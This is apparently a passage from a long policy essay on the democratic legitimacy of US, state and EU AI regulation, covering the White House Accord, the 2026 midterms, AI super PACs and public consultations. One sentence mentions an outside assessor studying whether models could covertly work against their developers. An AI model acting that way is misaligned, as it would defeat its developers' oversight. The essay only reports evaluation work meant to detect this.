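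The California attorney general's suit against OpenAI rests mainly on law older than SB 53. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. That could cost OpenAI far more than a penalty under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

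No court has tested these allegations yet. One is that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and a law against deceiving the public can make promises enforceable even when no AI statute required them. The legislators who passed these older laws had never heard of AI agents, so on Lazar's view of consent they did not knowingly authorise or forbid anything about them. But they decided that no business may endanger the public or lie to its customers, and it would be strange to exempt a business because its product is new.

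### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to replace most of its text with language closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and an office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

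In both California and New York, elected legislators voted to ban some releases and an elected governor removed the ban. Newsom published his reasons in a veto message, while Hochul negotiated her changes privately with legislative leaders, as New York governors often do. The private negotiations may have improved the final text, but they made the process worse because voters can't easily tell who asked for which change.

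Illinois has gone further than either in one respect, by requiring independent safety audits in its SB 315. The law firm Crowell & Moring singles out this requirement among the new state laws in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under SB 53, California may discover that a company has ignored its own framework only when an employee complains or something goes wrong, while an auditor can discover it earlier. But a compliance audit has the same weakness as the duty it checks, because a company with an undemanding framework can pass. California has since begun to address who counts as an auditor, with laws of October 2026 that create a process for validating AI auditors.

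The EU AI Act leaves companies less discretion. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice that they helped draft.

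Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and the provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. No Californian official has a comparable power under SB 53. The EU has therefore kept some control over limits on AI, though the Act does not set a pace for AI development or address whether developers should automate AI research.

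### Which elected body may decide

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override, or pre-empt, state laws. AI companies want Congress to replace differing state rules with a single national set. The dispute over pre-emption is often about costs, but also about which elected body has the right to decide.

The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 for a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The White House then tried other ways to limit these laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission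 (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflicted.

Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the FTC can override state laws. Whatever the courts decide, executive pre-emption has a weak claim to democratic authority, because Congress considered suspending state AI laws and refused. It may still be effective. Colorado replaced its AI act in May with a milder one based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

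Congress has the stronger claim to democratic legitimacy, and two of its members have proposed a bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in June. They introduced it in July as the FRONTIER Act. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

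The November elections, which gave the Democrats control of both houses from January 2027, changed the bill's prospects. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. None of this was law at the start of December.

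The case for a national rule is partly practical. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which were enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA also claims that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues more convincingly in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that conflicting requirements cost small firms the most and may drive some services out of a state.

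Democratic legitimacy is also an argument for a national rule. Most leading American developers are in California, so a Californian law on training shapes the models that people in Ohio use. Ohioans cannot vote for the state legislators who pass such a law, but voters in both states elect members of Congress.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that the states acted because Congress did not. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and leave fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. He said of the FRONTIER Act's three-year limit on state action that "three years is a lifetime in AI." PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the country's governors proposed a similar division in November, with support from both parties.

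That division seems sensible, but only if Congress actually regulates the risks it takes over. If it blocks state laws and passes no serious rules of its own, companies will make the decisions instead of legislators. A federal floor that allows more protective state laws avoids this, although a judge would probably have to decide which laws are "more protective". For example, a state might require audits but allow 15 days for incident reports, while federal law requires no audits but sets a three-day deadline for the reports.

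A late amendment to California's SB 53 pre-empted local regulation of frontier models, so the state has denied its own cities the freedom to regulate that it wants from the federal government. California can argue that a city is too small to regulate a global technology, but the federal government makes the same argument about California.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump's administration now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the Accord.

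Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and ensure that the models do not hack systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, as will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

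The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it names no agency to supervise compliance and contains no penalties. It also does not specify what an auditor must test, who qualifies as one, or whether anyone will publish the results. A company may hire and pay its own auditor, and the public may have to take the company's word that it passed.

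Finding an auditor everyone trusts would be hard even with better rules. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk. Under the Accord, each company can choose the evaluator whose critics concern it least, whereas a licensing body that answered to legislators could at least settle such complaints by a known procedure.

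There has been some progress since the signing. ITPro reports that OpenAI has four outside assessors, including METR, which will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research, which will study whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. These two assessments fit the third layer well. Goodfire's work fits it less well because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

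On 3 December officials and companies agreed on dates for several measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" for a board committee to meet by then. The White House announced the dates, but the Accord sets no penalty for missing them.

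Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force has 120 days from 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton wants the public to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", and his group is considering mandatory incident reporting. If that leads to a statute, the Accord will have been a first step towards it.

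The Accord may also have become partly enforceable by accident. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that the FTC might act against a company that breaks its public promises, much as Bonta relies on OpenAI's promises. The FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. But its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also helps to lead the Super Intelligence Force, might have to decide whether a company had broken an agreement that the president celebrated.

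### Whether the president's signature helps

The Accord has a better claim to democratic legitimacy than a company document that no elected official has endorsed. American voters elected Trump, and he may use his office to press companies to behave better. He also got six competitors to accept outside evaluation on the same day, which Congress had not managed in years.

However, the Accord is not a statute, because a president cannot enact one alone. Opposition members could not propose amendments or vote against it, and no member of Congress has to defend a vote for it. The signature gave the government no new powers. Trump's successor can ignore the Accord, and so can any company willing to accept the embarrassment. President Biden also backed the voluntary commitments of 2023, and companies' public record of keeping them was patchy.

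In June, after Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to review models before release, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions". The Accord is an agreement between a president and six companies, so it meets that standard only if the involvement of one democratic institution, the presidency, is enough. It is better understood as a company document that a president endorsed.

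Its clause on regular meetings may be the most worrying. Crowell & Moring note that it could raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued companies for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. The clause also poses a democratic problem, because if Congress later required every developer to follow whatever standards the six companies agreed on, those companies would be legislating for their rivals. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with most of the miners, set binding hours and wages for the rest. SB 53 avoids this problem because each company writes a framework only for itself.

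### A statute copied from a company's policy

Suppose that a legislature enacts a company's safety policy word for word, changing only the title. Elected legislators have now approved the text, and voters can find out who supported it. It also covers every developer, and the company's board can no longer remove a safeguard on its own. Someone who cares about who authorises the rules should therefore see a large improvement, even though the rules are the same.

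When a legislature enacts a company's policy, the gain in input legitimacy depends on what happened before the vote. If legislators held hearings, listened to the company's critics, considered alternatives and then decided that the company was right, there is little to object to. Courts often adopt good arguments from lawyers in the same way. If legislators voted on a text that only the company's lobbyists had read, the law would be valid and its opponents could campaign to repeal it, but it would have little more input legitimacy than the company's policy had.

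Some of the wording in company policies would also be ineffective if it were copied into law. When a company promises to "strongly consider" pausing, people learn something about its intentions, but a law with the same words would be almost impossible to break, because a company could comply by holding one meeting. If a policy designed around one company's internal structure became law, it could also force every competitor to reorganise, which would give that company an advantage that the legislators may not have noticed.

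A statute copied from a company's text would give the public more control over future changes than SB 53 does. California's legislators wrote SB 53 themselves, but it requires each company to follow a framework that the company can later rewrite. The copied statute would stay the same until legislators voted to change it. That would make it more democratic but slower to correct, which is a serious drawback if the company's original idea turns out to be wrong.

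### Accountability, transparency and representation

Unlike most company documents, the state laws make companies accountable to an outside body that can demand answers and impose penalties. In California, this is the attorney general, an elected official who must persuade a judge. Under SB 53, the attorney general can hold a company to its framework but cannot argue that the framework should have been stricter. Only the legislature can address that, by amending the law. Under the Accord, the company answers mainly to a committee of its own board.

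The public can learn more about how legislation is made than about the companies it governs. Anyone can read the list of late amendments to SB 53, though the list doesn't show who asked for them. Once the law is in force, the Office of Emergency Services may know that a model in internal use is dangerous while the public does not. Members of the public can read the whole Accord in a minute but may never see an audit.

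How much say people have in AI regulation depends on where they live. Voters in California elect the legislators who wrote SB 53, the governor who signed it and the attorney general who enforces it. Voters in Portugal do not, but they help elect the European Parliament, and the EU AI Act applies to American companies that sell their models in Portugal. Their representatives have some power over a model once a company puts it on the European market, but much less over one that the company keeps in California and uses to build its next model.

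## Elections and campaign money

An election gives the winners authority to hold office and pass laws, including laws on AI. Politicians often also claim an electoral mandate, meaning that voters have authorised a particular policy. A new senator who says her state elected her to slow down AI is claiming such a mandate, and she may be wrong even if she won easily.

### Why a mandate is hard to read

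In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that a president cannot learn from the vote count alone which policies his supporters wanted, because each of them cast one vote but had opinions on many issues.

A candidate can win an election even when most voters oppose their position on every issue. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Suppose five people choose between Smith and Jones, who disagree about AI, taxes and a war. Two voters agree with Smith about everything. Each of the other three agrees with Smith on one subject, a different one in each case, and with Jones on the other two, so all three vote for Jones, who wins by three votes to two. Yet three of the five voters support Smith's position on AI, and three support his positions on taxes and on the war. Jones can still claim a mandate for all three opposing policies.

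According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans in its exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates, presumably because they cared more about other things.

Turnout makes election results even harder to interpret. Roughly half of eligible Americans, and often more, don't vote in midterm elections, and the results don't show what they wanted. A party can also gain seats because its opponents stayed home or because people were tired of the president, without anyone changing their mind about policy.

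### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won 56 per cent of the House vote and Republicans 42 per cent, the widest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Democrats took at least 47 House seats from Republicans. They also gained nine Senate seats, which will give them a 56–44 majority, according to HeadTopics' *Democrats flipped 9 U.S. Senate seats* (2026).

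Some of the winners claimed a mandate on AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, calling the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Senator Ed Markey promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

The Democrats' win has other explanations. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the president's party has gained House seats at only two midterms since the Second World War, and that voters in 2026 were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The winners also disagree among themselves. Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, notes that they include democratic socialists and moderates who won in states Trump had carried, and expects each wing to claim credit for the victory.

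The best evidence that AI mattered is an August survey of 1,000 adults, which the researchers who ran it describe in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026). Among people who opposed data centres in their communities, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents still leaned towards the Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But some people may have started to oppose data centres because politicians they already liked opposed them.

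The exit polls have a similar limitation. Two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. CBS found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that they were not among the top issues for most voters. Both findings can be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors but rank only one first. A legislator can reasonably conclude from these answers that people are worried, but can't tell whether they want outside audits, limits on the pace of AI research or only cheaper electricity.

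Voters can influence policy without giving anyone a mandate, because candidates try to guess what voters want. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, first opposed any moratorium on data centres, then supported one after his Republican opponent pressured him. According to a project cited by the Associated Press that tracks candidates' positions on data centres, 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor wanted tighter rules. When both candidates in a race take the popular position, voters get the policy whoever wins, but the result is not evidence of how much they wanted it.

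### Voting on data centres directly

In some places people could vote on data centres without choosing a party. Voters approved 40 of 41 measures to restrict data centres, according to The Conversation, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine. NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. These counts combine somewhat different kinds of measures. The Conversation's count includes a ban on a type of battery storage in Kansas, and Gardner (2026) notes in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from zoning rules to bans.

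Forty wins out of 41 is still a remarkable record, and these votes are much clearer than the vote for Congress. But they don't show what the whole country thinks, because most ballots had no such question and people are more likely to organise a vote where opposition is already strong.

The votes were also mostly about local nuisances. When the August survey asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. A town that bans a data centre decides where the computers may go, but the company can build them elsewhere and use them for whatever it likes, including automating its own research. Bans in enough towns might slow AI development, though no town would have voted on whether to slow it.

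Voters could decide questions about AI more directly. The United States has no national referendum, but California and some other states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot, and a campaign could propose a rule on training AI models this way. Whoever drafted the question would have the same power as someone who writes the remit of a citizens' assembly.

### Two networks of donors

AI companies' executives and investors tried to influence the elections through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. There were two main networks, and both had an arm for each party.

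The super PAC Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light AI regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, according to *'I got crushed'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Brockman later backed out of a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees objected.

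Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a group that wants stronger safeguards, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) reports that the group's affiliate, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic stipulated that its money must not go towards elections. This restriction may limit campaign spending less than it appears to, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

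Published totals vary because they count different things. For example, UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a figure only for one network's spending in primaries.

| Source | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Public First in the midterms, by the group's own figures | More than $63 million |
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future in the midterms | At least $54 million |
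| Stan | All AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | Both networks, in primaries, from federal records | $50.7 million |
| UA.News | Leading the Future, in primaries | $27.38 million |

The first two figures add up to $117 million, far more than Stan's total. A small part of the gap is the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race, which a count of federal seats excludes. Public First's own figure may also include costs that outsiders do not count as spending on a seat. Even the highest total is small compared with the $445 million that Elon Musk spent.

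### The defeat of Alex Bores

The networks spent the most on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Fortune (2026) puts the support at $19 million, apparently because it includes spending by other groups that favour AI safety.

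Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote. Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by about two to one, which makes it hard to attribute his defeat to industry money. The result was not a clear rejection of his views either, since Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, Lasher told both companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

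Encode AI reports that Brad Carson, a founder of Public First, called the result a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because he thought pressure from his side had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Carson's side had just spent $15 million on a losing candidate, so he had reason to see it that way. But Brockman's withdrawn gift suggests that he was partly right.

### Safe seats and contested seats

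By wins alone, Leading the Future did better than Public First. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. Two of Leading the Future's races were undecided at the time of that count, and its Republican candidate later lost one of them, the Mississippi Senate race.

These success rates are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election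 races.

Leading the Future lost most of the competitive races it spent money on, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The largest sum was the $4.8 million that its Republican arm and a closely linked group spent on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". The network's Republican House candidates Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana also lost. So did several Republicans backed by Public First, though that group did better with Democrats.

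A few million dollars was not enough to elect Graham in a year when Republicans trailed by 14 points nationally and lost almost everywhere. This doesn't prove that the money was useless, since she might have lost by more without it.

Money probably matters more in primaries, where fewer people vote and many have never heard of the candidates. In a district that one party nearly always wins, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in the Democratic primary in North Carolina's 4th district, where she led by little more than 1,000 votes with a recount pending, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She won, and the money may well have made the difference. But money doesn't always win primaries either. Leading the Future had spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in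 Illinois by June, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker* (2026), and he lost.

### Advertisements that leave out AI

Many advertisements funded by AI money barely mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes one by Leading the Future's Republican arm that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was his support for investing in technology to "defeat China". Fortune (2026) found that AI and cryptocurrency groups in Illinois mostly promised to fight the Trump administration. An advertisement for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First, said she would never let voters down.

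Whether voters know what they are endorsing matters more for a mandate than how much is spent on a campaign. Lazar compared authorisation with consent, and consent is doubtful if people do not know what they are agreeing to. Someone who votes for Gober because Gober supports Trump has not authorised Leading the Future's position on state AI laws, even if Gober later votes for it.

A network's spending can also influence politicians without winning elections. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), one observer said that Bores would have had little influence as a junior member, and that the spending was meant as a message to other candidates who might take a side on regulation. If a legislator decides not to sponsor a bill because of what happened to Bores, the election results won't show it. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks that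 members now fear voters on this issue more than they fear pro-AI money, and the November results give them good reason to.

Stopping a law is also easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, where the Democrats will have 56. An opponent of regulation could block a bill by keeping 41 senators on its side. Companies can also lobby those senators. Federal law requires them to report each quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which bills they discussed, but not what they asked for.

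### Whether money spoils the claim to speak for voters

Critics of campaign money argue that a statute represents the public only if citizens have roughly equal influence over who writes it. Each citizen has one vote, but a few rich donors can also help decide which candidates have a realistic chance of winning, what voters hear about them and what legislators fear. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center told Scripps News that "a really small group of people" was behind Leading the Future. If those donors want weaker AI rules than most citizens do, the resulting laws may represent the donors better than the public.

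Networks on both sides spent money in Bores's race, which probably kept either one from dominating the debate. But both drew largely on people who made their money in technology, and NDTV Profit describes both as promoters of AI. They disagreed about how strictly to regulate it and whether states could do so. Neither network represented voters who wanted to stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Competition between two groups of donors can therefore leave out an option that many voters would support.

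Another reply is that much of the money failed. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This is a good reply to the claim that elections can be bought, but a weaker one to worries about close primaries and legislators who stay quiet. The 2026 elections were also unusually lopsided, and $5 million might decide a Senate race in a closer year.

The strongest reply is that spending is also speech. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government may not limit what corporations and unions spend independently on political speech. Candidates need money to reach voters, and a strict limit would tend to favour incumbents, who are already known. Without outside money, Bores would have had fewer ways to answer $8 million of attacks. People who build AI may also know of dangers that voters should hear about.

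This is a good reason to let donors speak, especially through advertisements that tell voters something about AI, but it doesn't show that a legislature elected with their help represents everyone else. It also doesn't justify anonymity. The same judgment upheld rules requiring groups to disclose who paid for political advertising. Public First nevertheless received millions of dollars from undisclosed donors, according to the Los Angeles Times, and voters cannot consider those donors' motives.

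### A popular view with a company's money behind it

Suppose donors from an AI company spend $1.6 million on a candidate who wants stricter AI safeguards, much as Public First did for Foushee. She wins her primary by 1,000 votes, then wins in November. Most voters agree with her. In May, Fox News (2026) found that 80 per cent of registered voters would put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation when regulating AI.

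She is entitled to her seat, and her constituents can vote her out. Her views on AI may also be closer to theirs than her opponent's were. Critics who object to campaign money only when it elects people they disagree with have no reason to object to her election.

But her opponent in the primary may have wanted the same safeguards. In that case, the money did not change the district's position on AI. Although the donors chose her for that one issue, their money may have decided who represents the district on other issues, such as health care and war.

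The legislator and her voters agree only in very general terms. Eighty per cent of the voters want protection, but hardly any have a view on how much computing power should bring a developer under the law. Her donors do have a view, and a threshold that suits their company may burden its rivals. Since few voters will notice where she sets the threshold, the threat of losing her seat gives her little reason to resist the donors.

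Observers will learn most from her conduct when her donors and her constituents want different things. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, has already faced such a conflict. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting him, but he endorsed state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

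## Public consultation

Governments learn little from elections about what the public wants done about AI, so they sometimes ask voters directly through public consultations. Respondents can give their views but have no vote, which puts consultation at level 1 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues use.

### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the American housing department on the subject, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. On the two lowest of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials only try to change the participants' minds. Informing, consultation and placation come next, and she called all three tokenism. In placation, a few citizens get seats on a committee where officials can outvote them. Citizens have real power over the decision only on the top three rungs: partnership,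 delegated power and citizen control.

Arnstein objected that consultation, the fourth rung of her ladder, lets officials claim to have considered every side while only some sides benefit. Professionals who run consultations tend to use a less critical scale, which goes from informing the public to empowering it, and on which each level is considered suitable for some purpose. Even on that scale, an organization that consults people promises to tell them how their input influenced the decision.

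A higher rung isn't always better, since it would be odd to let the self-selected people who answer a consultation bind everyone else.

### From the question to the answer

The organisation running a consultation chooses the question, which can reduce respondents' influence before they reply. In 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. According to NITRD, the federal computing research programme that published the replies, the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. People who opposed seeking dominance could still respond, but their objection would not answer the question.

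A consultation can also have too many questions. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia. The US consultation, on models whose weights anyone can download, had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

Few people hear about public consultations on AI. Colombia's science ministry gave the public just over a week in early 2024 to comment on its AI roadmap, and did not attach the draft to its announcement. It received 73 replies, 42 of them from academics. The American consultation drew 326 replies and the Australian one 510. Australia had allowed two months and held roundtables and an online town hall, which probably increased the number of replies, though news coverage of the Robodebt scandal may also have contributed.

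People who respond to public consultations differ in how well they can put their concerns in the terms officials use. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments on proposals by 44 American federal agencies. Industry comments were mostly about costs and law firms' comments were mostly about legal authority, both of which agencies have to address. Individuals raised concerns ranging from pollution to fairness, which are harder to turn into a single point that an official must answer.

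*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI. It found little sign that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical evidence, which is a common fear. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. But companies also have lobbyists, and earlier research it reviews found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had more influence on final rules.

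In *The People Have Spoken*, their study of the Action Plan comments, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to discard 485 submissions without meaningful policy input. One of their examples called AI a scam with "no place in the future of America". That comment takes a position on whether to build AI at all, though it would not help anyone draft a regulation. If officials sort consultation replies with a similar filter, they will mostly hear from people who already accept that AI should be built.

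The last step in a consultation is replying to respondents. American courts require agencies that make binding rules to respond to significant comments, and can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. This duty did not apply to the Action Plan, which only advised the government, or to OpenAI's feedback inbox.

The duty to respond seems to matter, though researchers disagree about how much. Spangher and colleagues found that agencies used the wording of about 11 per cent of the comments on provisions they rewrote and 26 per cent of those on provisions they added. These figures exclude comments on provisions that stayed the same, so they overstate the average comment's chance of being used. Love's study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment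 mainly to protect themselves in court, but they still have to give a reason, which most people who write to a government do not receive.

### The American AI Action Plan

The White House accepted comments from 6 February to 15 March 2025 and published 10,068 of them in April. The White House (2025) said the volume reflected "the deep interest Americans have in the future of AI".

Individuals sent 9,313 of the replies, or 93 per cent. The remaining 755 came from companies, universities, charities, local governments and other organisations. About 40 per cent of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, according to IFP, a think tank that built a searchable database of the recommendations.

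Nearly all the individuals who commented were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that compared the organisations' comments with the final plan. Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies mostly wanted light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws, though Anthropic also asked for mandatory security testing. Civil society groups emphasised civil liberties, safety and accountability more.

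The plan came out on 23 July. IAPP found that it met several common requests from organisations, including AI education, more electricity for data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It left out three others: copyright guidance, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. It also prioritised fighting "woke AI", which only a few of the organisations had emphasised.

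*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics in the letters with those in the plan by computer. It similarly found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns, while those of individuals were less visible.

Neither comparison shows that companies' letters changed the plan. Trump had declared an energy emergency on his first day in office, so he already wanted the extra power that companies requested for data centres. To show influence, a researcher would need to find a position that the administration changed after reading the comments. The evidence that individuals had little influence is stronger, because the plan left out their most common request. The White House could still cite their letters as proof of public interest, the use of consultation Arnstein objected to.

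### Copyright in Britain

The British government changed its position after a consultation on how copyright law should treat AI training. The consultation, launched in December 2024, set out four options. The government preferred to let developers train on published work unless the owner opted out. The alternatives were to leave the law unchanged, require a licence in every case, or allow training with no opt-out.

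The consultation received more than 11,500 replies by the end of February 2025, many from people and organisations in the creative industries. In a progress statement that December, the government reported that 88 per cent of those who used its online survey wanted licences to be required in every case, while only 3 per cent chose the government's preferred option. In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer had a preferred option, but it did not adopt the one most survey respondents wanted.

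These replies are poor evidence of what the British public wanted, since illustrators and songwriters had much more reason to write than people who don't sell creative work. Ministers also faced strong pressure from outside the consultation, as musicians campaigned against the opt-out and the House of Lords repeatedly amended a data bill to protect creators. To get that bill passed, ministers agreed to a legal duty to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI. The government therefore had to report back to Parliament, whereas the White House had no such duty after publishing its plan.

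### Canada's sprint

Canada's government consulted the public on a new AI strategy throughout October 2025, in what it called a "sprint", and received more than 11,300 replies. The questions were mostly about research, investment, adoption and infrastructure, with safety and public trust as one theme among several. A task force of invited experts advised the minister at the same time.

Early in 2026 the government published a summary of the replies. Respondents wanted Canadian control over data and computing power, but also stronger protection for privacy, jobs and creative work. To help sort the replies, the industry department had used language models, including one from Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose chief AI officer sat on the task force. This connection is not evidence of bias, but outsiders would need the original replies to check for it, and Aaronson and Moreno note that Canada,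 for privacy reasons, does not publish all the comments it receives.

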